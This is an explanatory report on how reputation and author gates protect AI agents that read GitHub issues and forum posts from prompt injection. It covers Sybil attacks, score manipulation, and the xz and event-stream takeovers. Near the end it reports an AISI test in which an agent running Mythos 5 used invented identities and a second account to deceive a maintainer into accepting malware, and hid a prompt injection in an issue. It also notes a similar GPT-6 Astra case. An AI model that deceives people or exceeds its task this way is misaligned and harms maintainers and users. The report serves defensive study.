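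A team can block a hijacked account's comments without the risk that comes with revoking its stolen token. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, warns that ChainDrop can install a program that checks the stolen GitHub token every minute and runs the attacker's commands as soon as the token stops working. Marinho advises disconnecting the infected computer from the network first. Unit 42 found the program's installer in its sample but no code that called it, whereas Microsoft describes a conditional route that attempts the installation. Given that disagreement, it is sensible to disconnect the computer before revoking the token, and the team can block the account's comments in the meantime.

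The list can't reflect a takeover until someone discovers it. Aikido and Elastic Security Labs caught the malicious packages within minutes because they scan new npm releases automatically. A comment aimed at an agent produces no release to scan, and an agent that starts automatically may act on the comment before any person reads it. Some thefts also stay hidden for much longer. In *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, Kovacs (2026) reported in October that a hacker had planted malware in a cloud company's command-line tool. Researchers traced the compromise of the developer's account to March.

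## Can fake accounts make one another look trustworthy?

Fake accounts can make one another look trustworthy wherever a gate counts endorsements and gives every endorser the same weight. A Sybil attack, in which one party runs many accounts, achieves almost nothing when a maintainer grants each role by hand. Scores that start from a few chosen accounts limit what fake accounts can gain, but only if real members are careful about whom they endorse.

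### Telling one person from a thousand

The attack got its name from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a computer, from an identity, the name others see. A site can ask a trusted authority which entity is behind each identity. Without such an authority, it can only test identities directly or accept those that other identities vouch for. Douceur proved that both methods fail except under unrealistic conditions.

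A direct test requires each identity to use up some resource, for example by solving a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members. If the site tests newcomers one at a time, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and pass as any number of members. Most sign-up checks have this weakness because people take them only once, when they join.

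A minimum account age, such as ClawHub's 14 days, is weaker still, because a thousand accounts can wait out the same two weeks together.

Suppose a community accepts anyone whom *q* existing members vouch for. Douceur showed that *q* colluding members can then bring in an unlimited number of fakes. If *q* is three, three colluders can vouch for one fake after another, and each fake can vouch for more. The rule works only if *q* is larger than the number of dishonest members in the whole community, which nobody knows.

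GitHub is a central authority, but it certifies only that an account exists, not that each account belongs to a different person. Maintainers who grant write access don't usually verify that either, but they grant few roles and give each one some thought, so an attacker can't collect a thousand of them.

### Attacks on a score

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) lists five kinds of attack. Three of them bear directly on author gates. The other two, combined attacks and attacks that stop a site from computing scores, matter less here.

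- **Self-promotion** raises the attacker's own score. Fake accounts can praise one another, and requiring proof of a real transaction doesn't fully solve this, because they can also trade with one another.
- **Slander** lowers someone else's score. Under ClawHub's early rule on user reports, four fake accounts would have been enough to hide a rival's skill.
- **Whitewashing** escapes a bad record, often by returning under a new name. If a project uses Vouch only as a blocklist, a denounced user can get past it by opening a new account.

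Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a score ignores negative reports, slander can't lower it, but honest members have no way to warn others about an account that promotes itself. Hoffman and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in how strongly a score reacts to complaints. If it reacts strongly, a bad actor's score falls quickly, but a small group can also ruin an honest person's reputation.

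A site can look for groups whose members endorse almost nobody outside the group. Hoffman and colleagues note that finding such a group is NP-complete in general, so no known method is always fast on large networks. In practice, a thousand accounts that all endorse one another would be easy to spot, so a competent attacker would use a sparser pattern of endorsements.

### Why cheap names make people distrust newcomers

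Whitewashing also harms honest people. Loiseau (2016) illustrates this with a simple game in the lecture course *Network Economics*. In each round, players meet in pairs, and each cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1. Someone who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. A gain in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same gain now, with δ between 0 and 1.

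Suppose first that names are permanent and that nobody cooperates with a known cheat. An honest player earns 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A cheat earns 2 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty earns at least as much as cheating if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2, so players who care enough about the future are honest.

If new names are free, a cheat can return under another name and earn 2 in every round, so cheating always earns more than honesty. If a new name costs *f*, cheating gains 1 extra today but costs *f* in the next round, which is worth δ*f* today. Honesty therefore also requires δ*f* ≥ 1. With δ at 0.9, a new name has to cost at least 1.11, slightly more than the extra gain from cheating once.

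That condition is hard to meet for a project whose agent can access publishing tokens, because a successful injection could be worth far more to an attacker than any fee an honest bug reporter would pay to open an account.

Communities usually distrust newcomers instead of charging them an entry fee. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's 2001 analysis found that a community with cheap names has to distrust newcomers, which is inefficient, unless names are free but impossible to replace. Friedman and Resnick also showed how to build such a system with standard cryptography. GitHub and most forums don't have one, so a gate that hides newcomers' bug reports also hides those from honest people, because it can't distinguish them from returning attackers.

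### Why treating all accounts alike fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric function can solve the problem. Symmetric functions are a very broad class of formulas that compute scores from the pattern of endorsements alone. They include formulas that give more weight to endorsements from people who are themselves well endorsed. Traupman explains that relabelling the accounts does not change the scores these functions produce.

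Symmetry makes a gate fail. To see why, suppose Alice is the most trusted member of a community and Mallory, who has a poor score, wants to pass as trusted.

1. Mallory maps the community's endorsements, with a point for each account and an arrow from each endorser to the person endorsed.
2. Mallory opens a fake copy of every account, including Alice's, and has the copies endorse one another in exactly the same pattern. No real member has to do anything.
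3. The network now consists of two identical halves. If every account swapped places with its copy, the pattern would look the same.
4. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern, so it must give Alice and the fake Alice the same score.
5. Any threshold that admits Alice also admits the fake Alice. The gate can keep out the fake only by shutting out its most trusted member.

The function may lower Alice's score when the copies appear, but it must lower the fake's score equally. A more elaborate formula doesn't help if it uses only the pattern.

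Copying a large community would take many accounts, but Loiseau shows that no symmetric function can fully protect a ranking, even from an attacker who can add only one account.

The argument no longer holds if the community picks some accounts as starting points. Mallory can copy Alice's endorsements but can't make the community pick the fake Alice as one, so the two halves are no longer identical. This makes resistance possible, and Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which a function achieves it.

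Choosing starting points isn't enough by itself, because some formulas let trust circulate. PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, follows an imaginary reader who clicks on links at random and sometimes jumps to a new page. Suppose the reader always jumps to a trusted account and otherwise follows endorsements, with an 85% chance of continuing at each step. An attacker's account receives visits from real members at a rate *x*. The attacker now has it endorse only one fake, which endorses it back. Each visit then leads to another visit two steps later with probability 0.85², so the account's total *v* satisfies

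*v* = *x* + 0.85²*v*, which gives *v* = *x* / (1 − 0.7225) ≈ 3.6*x*

One fake account has more than tripled the attacker's score, assuming no earlier endorsements led back to the attacker. The gain is still limited, and an attacker whom no real member endorses gets nothing. Prost similarly writes that pre-trusted members limit Sybil attacks in EigenTrust, a related method for file-sharing networks, but don't make it Sybil-proof.

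### A thousand fakes and two real endorsements

A maximum-flow rule stops trust from circulating in this way. Each endorsement can carry at most one unit of trust, in one direction. Trust starts at the chosen accounts, and an account's score is the most trust that can reach it at once.

Suppose 1,000 fake accounts all endorse one another, and two real members have each endorsed one of them. If the gate counts endorsements, each fake account has at least 999, probably far more than the project's founder has.

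Under the maximum-flow rule, all trust that reaches a fake has to enter the group through the two real endorsements. In general, for any group *X* that contains the account *v* but none of the chosen accounts,

score(*v*) ≤ the number of endorsements that enter *X* from outside

The limit here is two. The fakes have 999,000 endorsements among themselves, but these can only pass on the two units that came in from outside, so adding another million fakes would not raise the limit.

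However, the limit applies to each score separately. The gate computes the flow to each fake from scratch, so all 1,000 may score 2. None gets in if the threshold is 3, but they all might if it is 2. To limit how many get in, the community can run a single calculation for everyone in which each admitted account uses up a unit of trust, so that at most two fakes pass. According to Prost, the trust measure of Advogato, an earlier online community, limited fake accounts with a similar flow calculation.

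For an agent, the reputation threshold matters more than the number of fakes, because an attacker needs only one admitted account to deliver an injection. Limiting the number of fakes helps more when accounts vote, because 1,000 admitted fakes could outvote the real members on which comment the agent reads first.

Maximum flow prevents attackers from raising their own scores with fake accounts, but Loiseau points out that it doesn't fully protect rankings. An account that passes trust on to many others can move up the ranking by withdrawing its endorsements, which lowers the other accounts' scores without raising its own. The same trick could push honest newcomers below a gate's threshold.

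### When real members endorse carelessly

Whether the fakes pass now depends on how many real endorsements the attacker can get. With a threshold of 3, three endorsements are enough to let the whole group pass, provided each carries a separate unit of trust.

Suppose an attacker sends friendly requests to 200 members, and each independently agrees with probability *p*. The table gives the chance that the attacker gets enough endorsements for illustrative values of *p*.

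| Endorsements needed | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 98% |
| 3 | 8% | 76% |
| 6 | less than 0.1% | 21% |

A higher threshold helps, but it also excludes an honest newcomer whom only two people know. It helps less when members readily agree to the attacker's requests, and on a large site the attacker can ask more people.

The harm from careless endorsements also depends on who makes them. A member who receives one unit of trust can pass on only one, even after endorsing 50 fakes. A starting account has no such limit, so if its owner endorses 50 fakes, 50 units can reach the group. A community should therefore choose its starting accounts cautiously and perhaps limit how many people each may endorse.

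Software that detects fake accounts from their connections makes a similar assumption. Prost notes that two such methods, SybilGuard and SybilRank, assume that honest members are well connected to one another and have few links to fakes. Later researchers showed that attackers can defeat such methods by targeting the edge of the network, where honest members have few connections.

Endorsements on forums are especially easy to get. People upvote a post because it is funny or useful, usually without knowing anything about its author. If a gate counts each upvote as a statement that the author is trustworthy, an attacker can get dozens of real endorsements without deceiving anyone about who they are.

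### Fake reviews in an agent registry

The best recent measurements come from ERC-8004, a public registry where AI agents can register an identity and clients can leave feedback about them. It runs on several blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company controls). *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the registry's records on three of these blockchains from its launch in early 2026 until 13 May. By then, it had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback.

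| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose scores those reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback after removing it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry bars an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but it checks only their registered addresses, so the owner can open another address and review the agent from there. Reviewers can include proof that they paid for the service, but this is optional, and Xiong and colleagues found that feedback was rarely backed by a verifiable interaction.

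Some of the reviewers the researchers flagged for coordinated behaviour could be honest people who happened to act alike. The cost of manipulation is harder to dispute. At the median price on Base, a dollar pays for about 370 manipulations.

Cost alone doesn't explain the differences between the chains. Faking a reputation cost about 13 times as much on Ethereum as on BNB Smart Chain, yet Ethereum had a larger share of flagged reviewers. Those reviewers' feedback affected a much smaller share of Ethereum's agents, so they apparently concentrated on fewer targets.

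Identities were also easy to create in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, and 1% of the wallets owned 58.5% of all the agents. Owning many agents isn't an attack in itself, but a gate that counted each agent as a separate party would greatly overestimate how many people were involved.

### Making endorsements cost money

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a rating system for a market where AI agents buy services from one another. It bases ratings on payments instead of reviews, and each buyer gets their own ratings. To rate an unfamiliar provider, the system traces payment records from the buyer to a provider they already use, then to that provider's other customers, and then to the unfamiliar provider.

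The strictest version is a maximum-flow rule in which each link carries no more than the customer paid. Suppose Bob has paid $10 to a translation service, and an attacker wants a fake service to score 2 with Bob. The attacker opens a fake customer account and uses it to pay $2 to the translation service, which keeps the money. The fake customer then pays $2 to the fake service. The attacker owns both accounts, so this second payment costs only a fee, and the whole attack costs about $2. However much the attacker spends, the score can't exceed 10, because Bob paid only $10.

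Simpler ratings are much cheaper to manipulate. If the market ranks providers by their number of customers, the attacker can create 1,000 fake customers to pay the fake service and lose only the fees.

Ramji and colleagues tested the idea on 66 million payments made between March and August 2026, simulating attacks on the ratings of 813 buyers. Manipulating a relaxed version of the flow rule cost the attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for a standard method that counts shared customers. The relaxed version was also better at predicting which new provider a buyer would use next. It ranked that provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for ranking by number of customers.

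The protection is modest in dollar terms. The market's 162,882 buyers spent $6.1 million in total, an average of about $37 each, and 20% of that is roughly $7.50. That amount would deter someone selling a one-cent service but not someone who wants the credentials that a buyer's agent holds. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses.

A forum could copy Anduin's personal starting point, but not its payments. An agent's owner could choose 20 authors whose judgement they respect, and the gate could measure how much trust flows from those 20 to everyone else. But most votes are free, so the gate would lack the expense that makes Anduin's links hard to fake.

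### A forum full of agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post and comment, is the closest thing to a large test of open identities on a forum. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that the site hosted more than 1.5 million agents by 27 February 2026. Its sample of 228,684 posts, collected over 17 days, came from about 39,500 accounts, a small fraction of the site's agents.

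To post, an agent has to pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop abuse. But a person can solve it by hand or give it to a language model, then post through the site's API. Passing the test therefore doesn't reliably show that an account belongs to an independent agent, let alone that each account has a different owner.

10a Labs found two coordinated spam campaigns that posted thousands of messages in short bursts, peaking at about 5,000 posts in one minute. It also classified 3,378 posts, or 1.5%, as malicious, including attempts to steal credentials and to get agents to install untrusted skills. The malicious posts appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and automation, where an agent would go for help.

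The study shows that one party can produce as many posts as a crowd would on such a site. A gate there that relied on agreement among many accounts could therefore be relying on posts from one person's script. The study didn't count the people behind the accounts or measure whether fake accounts raised one another's scores.

### Six accounts and 500 pull requests

The prt-scan campaign of spring 2026 used throwaway GitHub accounts. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces them to one attacker through their email addresses, matching pull requests and an unusual branch name that began with "prt-scan".

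| Account | Active in 2026 | Malicious pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| testedbefore | 11–13 March | 10 |
| beforetested-boop | 13–16 March | 47 |
| 420tb | 28 March | 11 |
| 69tf420 | 28–29 March | not stated |
| elzotebo | 2 April | 13 |
| ezmtebo | 2–3 April | more than 475 |

The attacker looked for projects with a workflow setting that gives a stranger's pull request access to the project's secrets. Each pull request was labeled as a build configuration update but contained code to steal credentials. According to Wiz, the last account opened its first malicious pull request two minutes after it was created, but SafeDep's *prt-scan* puts the launch a day after sign-up. SafeDep also found that the account had no followers and 46 repositories, all copied from other people.

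The accounts made no effort to look trustworthy, and fewer than 10% of the attempts that Wiz analysed succeeded. Most of the successes were against small hobby projects and exposed only short-lived credentials, but the attacker also compromised two npm packages and stole some longer-lasting cloud credentials. Larger targets, including Sentry and NixOS, blocked the attack with some combination of approval for first-time contributors, limits on who could start a workflow, and rules about which files could trigger it.

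This is good evidence that role-based trigger gates stop crude attacks from new accounts. The targeted workflows did not use a language model, but a gate that checks who may start a run works the same way when the workflow runs an agent.

A minimum account age would have stopped the last account on 2 April. But if the attacker had opened it when the campaign began on 11 March, it would have been 22 days old by then and could have passed ClawHub's 14-day rule.

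### Role-based gates

Fake accounts can't make one another collaborators, and thumbs-up reactions from strangers, however many, don't raise an account's category in GitHub's filter. Even the lower "contributor" category requires a commit, and on a well-run project someone with write access has to accept it, so fake accounts can't give one another that status either.

The attacker can still try to influence the person who grants the roles. Several fake accounts can praise a contributor or complain that a maintainer is too slow, as they did before the xz backdoor. A maintainer should give little weight to support from people they don't know, however many there seem to be.

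Blocked lists are weaker than lists of trusted people because a banned person can open a new account that isn't on the list. This matters most for a triage agent with the minimum set to none, since an attacker needs only a new email address to reach it again.

### Score-based gates

A forum shouldn't let an agent with valuable permissions trust an author because of a vote total, a follower count or any other score that treats all accounts alike. Cheng and Friedman's result means that no formula using endorsements alone can stop fake accounts from inflating such a score. The site would need outside information, such as verified identities, payments or a list of accounts it already trusts.

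Starting accounts are probably the most practical choice, since an agent's owner can name a few without the site's help. The owner still has to set the threshold above the number of careless endorsements an attacker could plausibly collect, which may be large on a busy forum. An endorsement should also mean that one person vouches for another, so an upvote on a joke shouldn't count.

Making reputation scores harder to manipulate can also make them less accurate for honest people. Prost tested a rule that scores each account by the lowest of several signals, so inflating one signal gains an attacker nothing unless the others rise too. In simulations on synthetic data, networks of fake accounts lost rank once they went beyond small amounts of manipulation. But honest accounts' ranks also matched their quality less closely, because someone who does excellent work may still be weak on one signal.

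### Shared vouching lists

Vouch largely avoids this problem within a single project, because vouched users can't bring in others. A thousand fake accounts could enter only if people with permission to vouch approved them.

A project that imports other projects' lists also relies on everyone who can vouch in those projects. If it imports ten lists, each with five people who can vouch, any one of 50 more people can admit a stranger, even by mistake. This is Douceur's rule with *q* set to one. Requiring vouches from two of the ten projects would stop a single careless or dishonest maintainer. That works only if different people run the two projects, and it excludes good contributors known in only one.

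A project should import a list only if its maintainers know and trust the people who keep it. rosslazer's program collects every Vouch file on GitHub without that check. Weighting the files by stars doesn't replace it, because anyone can create a project and every account's star counts equally. An attacker could open a project, star it from 1,000 fake accounts and publish a file that vouches for all of them. Nobody has reported such an attack, and the program could be made more resistant to one by starting from a few chosen projects and measuring how much trust flows from them to the rest.

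Imported denunciations need similar care, because if one project's denunciation blocks someone everywhere, a malicious maintainer can silence an honest contributor across many projects. It is safer to treat an outside denunciation as a reason for a maintainer to review the account, especially since an attacker can return under another name and an honest contributor probably won't.

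## Can an attacker earn trust slowly and then abuse it?

Yes, and the clearest case is the backdoor in xz, a compression library widely used on Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the library for more than two years, became a maintainer, and then published two releases that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. No AI agent was involved, but an author gate would have trusted Tan for the same reasons the project did. Tan really had written the patches and received maintainer rights from the previous maintainer.

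### How Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained xz since 2009, mostly alone and as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Tan's first patch to 29 October 2021. The patch added a file of editor settings. A month later Tan sent a fix for a build problem, and more harmless patches followed. On 7 February 2022, Collin merged the first commit that listed Tan's email address as the author.

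That April, someone called Jigar Kumar began complaining on the mailing list that Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether the Java version of xz still had a maintainer. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that "the current maintainer lost interest or doesn't care to maintain anymore." Collin replied that xz was a hobby project and mentioned long-term health problems. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested handing the project to someone else. By 29 June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

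Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, fake accounts that one party uses to simulate support. Many of the email addresses in the campaign appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) counted eight new people on the mailing list in this phase, six of whom were active only in this phase. They found no direct link between these accounts and Tan.

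Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation on 28 October 2022 and was merging changes directly by 30 December. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) also dates the first sign that Tan could commit alone to that December. Przymus and Durieux instead say that Tan created the GitHub organisation on 12 December and so owned it from the start. Tan published a first release, version 5.4.2, on 18 March 2023, according to the *Timeline*.

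### The backdoor and its discovery

The attack needed several pieces, and Tan put them in place separately:

1. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed a small speed improvement that let xz choose between versions of a function when a program starts. Collin and Tan merged it. It may have been innocent, but it gave the backdoor a way to run early.
2. On 23 February 2024 Tan added test files with malicious code hidden inside them. Compression libraries often include damaged or odd-looking files for testing, so nobody had much reason to inspect these.
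3. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0. The release archive contained a modified build script that was not in the public repository. When a distribution built its xz package, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the library.
4. On some Linux distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly. The backdoor replaced the function that checks a login key, so the attacker could run commands without logging in.

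The code caused errors in a memory-checking tool, and on 9 March Tan released version 5.6.1 with a disguised fix. The login program loaded xz through software called systemd, whose developers had meanwhile merged a change that would have closed this route. Tan and some otherwise unknown accounts pressed distributions to adopt the new version quickly.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login takes 0.3 seconds without the backdoor and 0.8 seconds with it. Freund alerted Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day. The backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

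### How GitHub's filter would have labelled Tan

Tan's early patches went to a mailing list, which GitHub's integrity filter does not cover. The table applies today's rules as if all of the discussion had taken place on GitHub.

| Date | Event | Level of Tan's text |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | First patch | none or unapproved |
| 7 February 2022 | Collin merges a commit by Tan | comments unapproved, the commit merged |
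| April–June 2022 | Kumar and Ens press Collin | comments unapproved |
| 28 October 2022 | Tan joins the organisation | comments approved |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan merges changes directly | comments approved, commits merged |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Hidden code and version 5.6.0 | comments approved, commits merged |
| 9 March 2024 | Version 5.6.1 | comments approved, commits merged |
| After 28 March 2024 | Freund reports the backdoor | blocked, once someone lists the account |

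At the default setting, an agent would have read Tan's comments from 28 October 2022 onwards, starting 16 months before the backdoor. This was two months before there was any sign that Tan could change the code, because the filter accepts comments from an organisation's members whether or not they have write access. During those two months, getting an agent to act would have let Tan do something that the account alone did not allow. After that, Tan could change the code directly.

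Kumar and Ens had no role in the project, so the filter's default setting would have hidden their messages from an agent. That would not have helped, because they were writing to Collin, who decided whom to trust. Once Tan was a member, if the project had reactions turned on, a thumbs-up from Tan would also have been enough to show an agent other people's comments, including anything Hans Jansen wrote.

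The modified build script would have had no level at all, because it was only in the release archive, which the filter doesn't grade.

### event-stream, 2018

The attacker who took over event-stream had to do much less work. The JavaScript package had about 1.5 million downloads a week, according to *A Systematic Analysis of the Event Stream*. In 2018 a user called right9ctrl offered to take over its maintenance, and Dominic Tarr, who no longer did much with it, agreed.

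npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018) reports that the new maintainer added a malicious dependency on 9 September. The code did nothing on most computers. It targeted developers of Copay, a cryptocurrency wallet, and got into several of the wallet's releases, where it stole keys from accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. npm learned of it on 26 November, 78 days later. As with xz, the discovery was partly luck. Wayne, in *stamping on eventstream*, says that someone noticed because the code called an outdated cryptographic function.

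CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* says that right9ctrl made a series of meaningful contributions before the handover, so there was at least some reputation farming, though nothing suggests an effort like Tan's. A role-based gate can't distinguish the two cases because it checks only whether the account currently has the role. If Tarr had made right9ctrl a collaborator on GitHub, the filter would have let right9ctrl's comments through immediately.

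### A record built by machine

An AI agent has since shown how quickly a machine can build a real record. An account named Kai Gritun appeared on GitHub on 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks, according to *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (Apostol, 2026). The findings come from Socket, a company that looks for malicious open-source code. Socket learned of the account when the agent emailed Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer, offering to work on a database he maintains. The email disclosed that the sender was an autonomous AI agent, but the GitHub profile did not.

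According to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026), the agent's pull requests led to 23 commits across 22 projects. The agent then cited its accepted work when it approached maintainers, and its profile advertised paid help with OpenClaw. This is reputation farming for gain, but nobody has shown that it was malicious. The code passed human review, and Socket acknowledged that it improved the projects.

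Under GitHub's definitions, those commits would have made Kai Gritun a contributor in 22 projects. Its comments there would have reached the filter's middle level, "unapproved", which GitHub recommends as the minimum for triage. One accepted commit is enough to become a contributor, and the definition has no requirement for the commit's size or for a human author. Kai Gritun would still have been below the default setting in all 22 projects, because no number of accepted patches makes an account a member or collaborator.

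By definition, a first-time contributor gets the middle level without any accepted work, but GitHub may not give newcomers that category in practice. *First-contribution autolabeler*, a change to a script that labels newcomers' pull requests, works around a suspected GitHub bug that returns "none" for them. If that is typical, the first accepted commit moves someone from the bottom of the ordinary scale to the middle.

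### Records padded with other people's work

Some accounts try to build a reputation without contributing. In June 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation warned that accounts were commenting on and approving issues and pull requests that projects had closed long before. On a GitHub profile this can look like participation in well-known projects. It wouldn't affect GitHub's filter, because comments and approvals don't make anyone a contributor, but a gate that scored authors on their activity might score these accounts too highly.

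*Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Solar Designer, 2024) reproduces the warning and describes a more worrying trick. The Linux kernel project accepts changes by email and uses GitHub only to show a copy of the code. On 31 March 2024, a developer emailed a set of changes to Linus Torvalds, who leads the project. About two hours later, an unrelated person opened a GitHub pull request containing the same commits. When Torvalds accepted the emailed version and the copy on GitHub updated, GitHub marked the stranger's pull request as merged.

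The filter gives merged pull requests its highest level, so by the published rules, a pull request's description could reach an agent even at the strictest setting when its author had never contributed anything. Nobody has reported trying this against an agent, and it would work only on projects that accept changes somewhere else and copy them to GitHub. GitHub could prevent it by checking that someone merged the pull request on GitHub itself.

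The foundation also recommended locking old threads. Solar Designer objected that late follow-ups are sometimes very useful and belong in the original thread.

### When does farming pay?

Let *V* be the value of the abuse to the attacker, *p* the chance that the project accepts the attacker, *c* the monthly cost of the work and *T* the number of months. Farming pays on average if

*pV* > *cT*, or equivalently *V* > *cT*/*p*

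Tan's first patch came nearly 28 months before the first backdoored release. Suppose *p* is 0.2. If a skilled person's part-time work costs $5,000 a month, the payoff has to exceed 5,000 × 28 / 0.2 = $700,000. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50 a month, the payoff has to exceed only $7,000. These costs are illustrative, since nobody knows what the xz attack cost.

An attacker who only wants an agent to read their text can stop building trust much earlier. In the table, *p* is still 0.2, and the first three times come from the xz case.

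| What the attacker needs | *T* in months | Break-even payoff at $5,000 a month | At $50 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a release | 28 | $700,000 | $7,000 |
| Membership of the organisation | 12 | $300,000 | $3,000 |
| One accepted commit | 3.3 | $82,500 | $825 |
| One accepted commit, at Kai Gritun's speed | 0.5 | $12,500 | $125 |

Keeping *p* the same in every row is unrealistic, because getting a typo fix accepted is easier than becoming a maintainer. A value of 0.2 is at least plausible for a single commit, since Kai Gritun got commits into 22 of the 95 repositories it approached.

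The formula also assumes that a trusted attacker succeeds. That was nearly true for Tan, who controlled the releases, but an agent may read an injection and ignore it. If the injection works 5% of the time, the overall chance in the third row falls from 0.2 to 0.01, and the break-even payoff at $50 a month rises from $825 to $16,500. A resistant model therefore makes farming less attractive even though it can't detect farmed accounts. The attacker may get several attempts before anyone notices, which lowers the break-even payoff.

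An attacker can also use an agent to work on many projects at once, which helps if they don't care which one lets them in. Suppose an agent works on 95 projects for 28 months at a total cost of $50 a month, and each project has a 2% chance of accepting it. The attacker can expect 1.9 acceptances and breaks even if each is worth about $740. If the projects decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 85%.

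Farming can also pay for itself. An agent can sell services on the strength of its record, as Kai Gritun tried to do, and the income reduces *c*. Once that income covers the running costs, the attacker can wait as long as necessary for a good opportunity.

### What automation does not shorten

An agent can write a hundred patches in a day, but maintainers still have to review them. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) studied 294 widely used projects and found that pull requests rose after 2025 while the share merged fell, most steeply for one-time contributors. Farmers therefore compete for maintainers' attention with everyone else who has a coding agent, which probably lowers *p* and lengthens *T*. But an exhausted maintainer may check each patch less carefully, or be more willing to hand over the project, as Tarr was.

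An agent can't shorten every wait. It can't make an account older or make a project need a new maintainer. xz was unusual in having one overworked maintainer and being part of many login systems, and Tan still spent 14 months getting commit access. Tan then waited for upcoming Red Hat and Debian releases, according to Przymus and Durieux, and more computing power wouldn't have brought those releases forward.

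Pressuring maintainers is easier to automate. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a hacking exercise in which they had open internet access and some safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the maintainers and, without being told to deceive anyone, used invented identities to press one of them to accept the code.

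Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent hid the malware behind a genuine bug fix. After another GitHub user warned the maintainer, the agent used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the code and found it safe. The maintainer still rejected the code. AISI cautions that the set-up helped cause this behaviour, partly because a faulty prompt in some runs made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope. In September, Gooding's *New AISI Report* (2026) described similar behaviour from an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, this time against simulated projects.

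The Mythos 5 agent applied roughly as much pressure in a day and a half as Kumar and Ens had over two months, but it had no track record to support it. It also hid a prompt injection for coding agents in a GitHub issue. An author gate is good at stopping this kind of injection, because its default setting would have removed an issue from an unknown account. An attacker who patiently built a record, as Kai Gritun did, and then used the Mythos agent's tactics would be much harder to stop, but nobody has reported such an attack so far.

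### Could a project have stopped Tan?

Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, warned that the recently discovered xz attack might not be an isolated case. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names, asking it to make the senders maintainers of a popular project in which they had hardly taken part. The foundation refused. The warning signs they list include endorsements from other unknown people, false urgency and files that humans can't read.

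Those signs are useful, but a careful attacker can avoid most of them. Przymus and Durieux found that only eight of Tan's commits contained malicious code and much of Tan's other behaviour resembled an enthusiastic volunteer's. The proposals below would change how trust works instead of relying on a maintainer to notice something odd.

#### Trust that decays

A gate could give old contributions less weight. Suppose each contribution is worth one point and loses half its value every six months. The score of someone who makes four contributions a month will level off at about 35 points. If they stop, it will drop to about 17 after six months and 9 after a year.

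Decay would remove dormant accounts from the trusted group, which reduces the risk of account takeover. It would not have affected Tan, who remained active from the first patch until the discovery. Farmers keep making good contributions, and an agent can do this more reliably than a volunteer with a job and a family, so decay is harder on honest people who take a break than on farmers.

Forgetting bad conduct is even riskier. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2011) describes a market that punishes a seller over a fixed number of later sales. The seller can cheat every real customer and then make enough fake sales to use up the punishment. If a community's scores decay, confirmed abuse should fade more slowly than praise, and only with time.

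#### Rights granted in steps

A project can give newcomers small powers first and larger ones later. The xz project more or less did this. Tan sent patches for three months before Collin merged one, waited until the end of 2022 for commit access, and published a first release the following March. At each step, Collin had good evidence that Tan had used the previous powers well. The steps made the attack slower and more work, but Tan was willing to wait.

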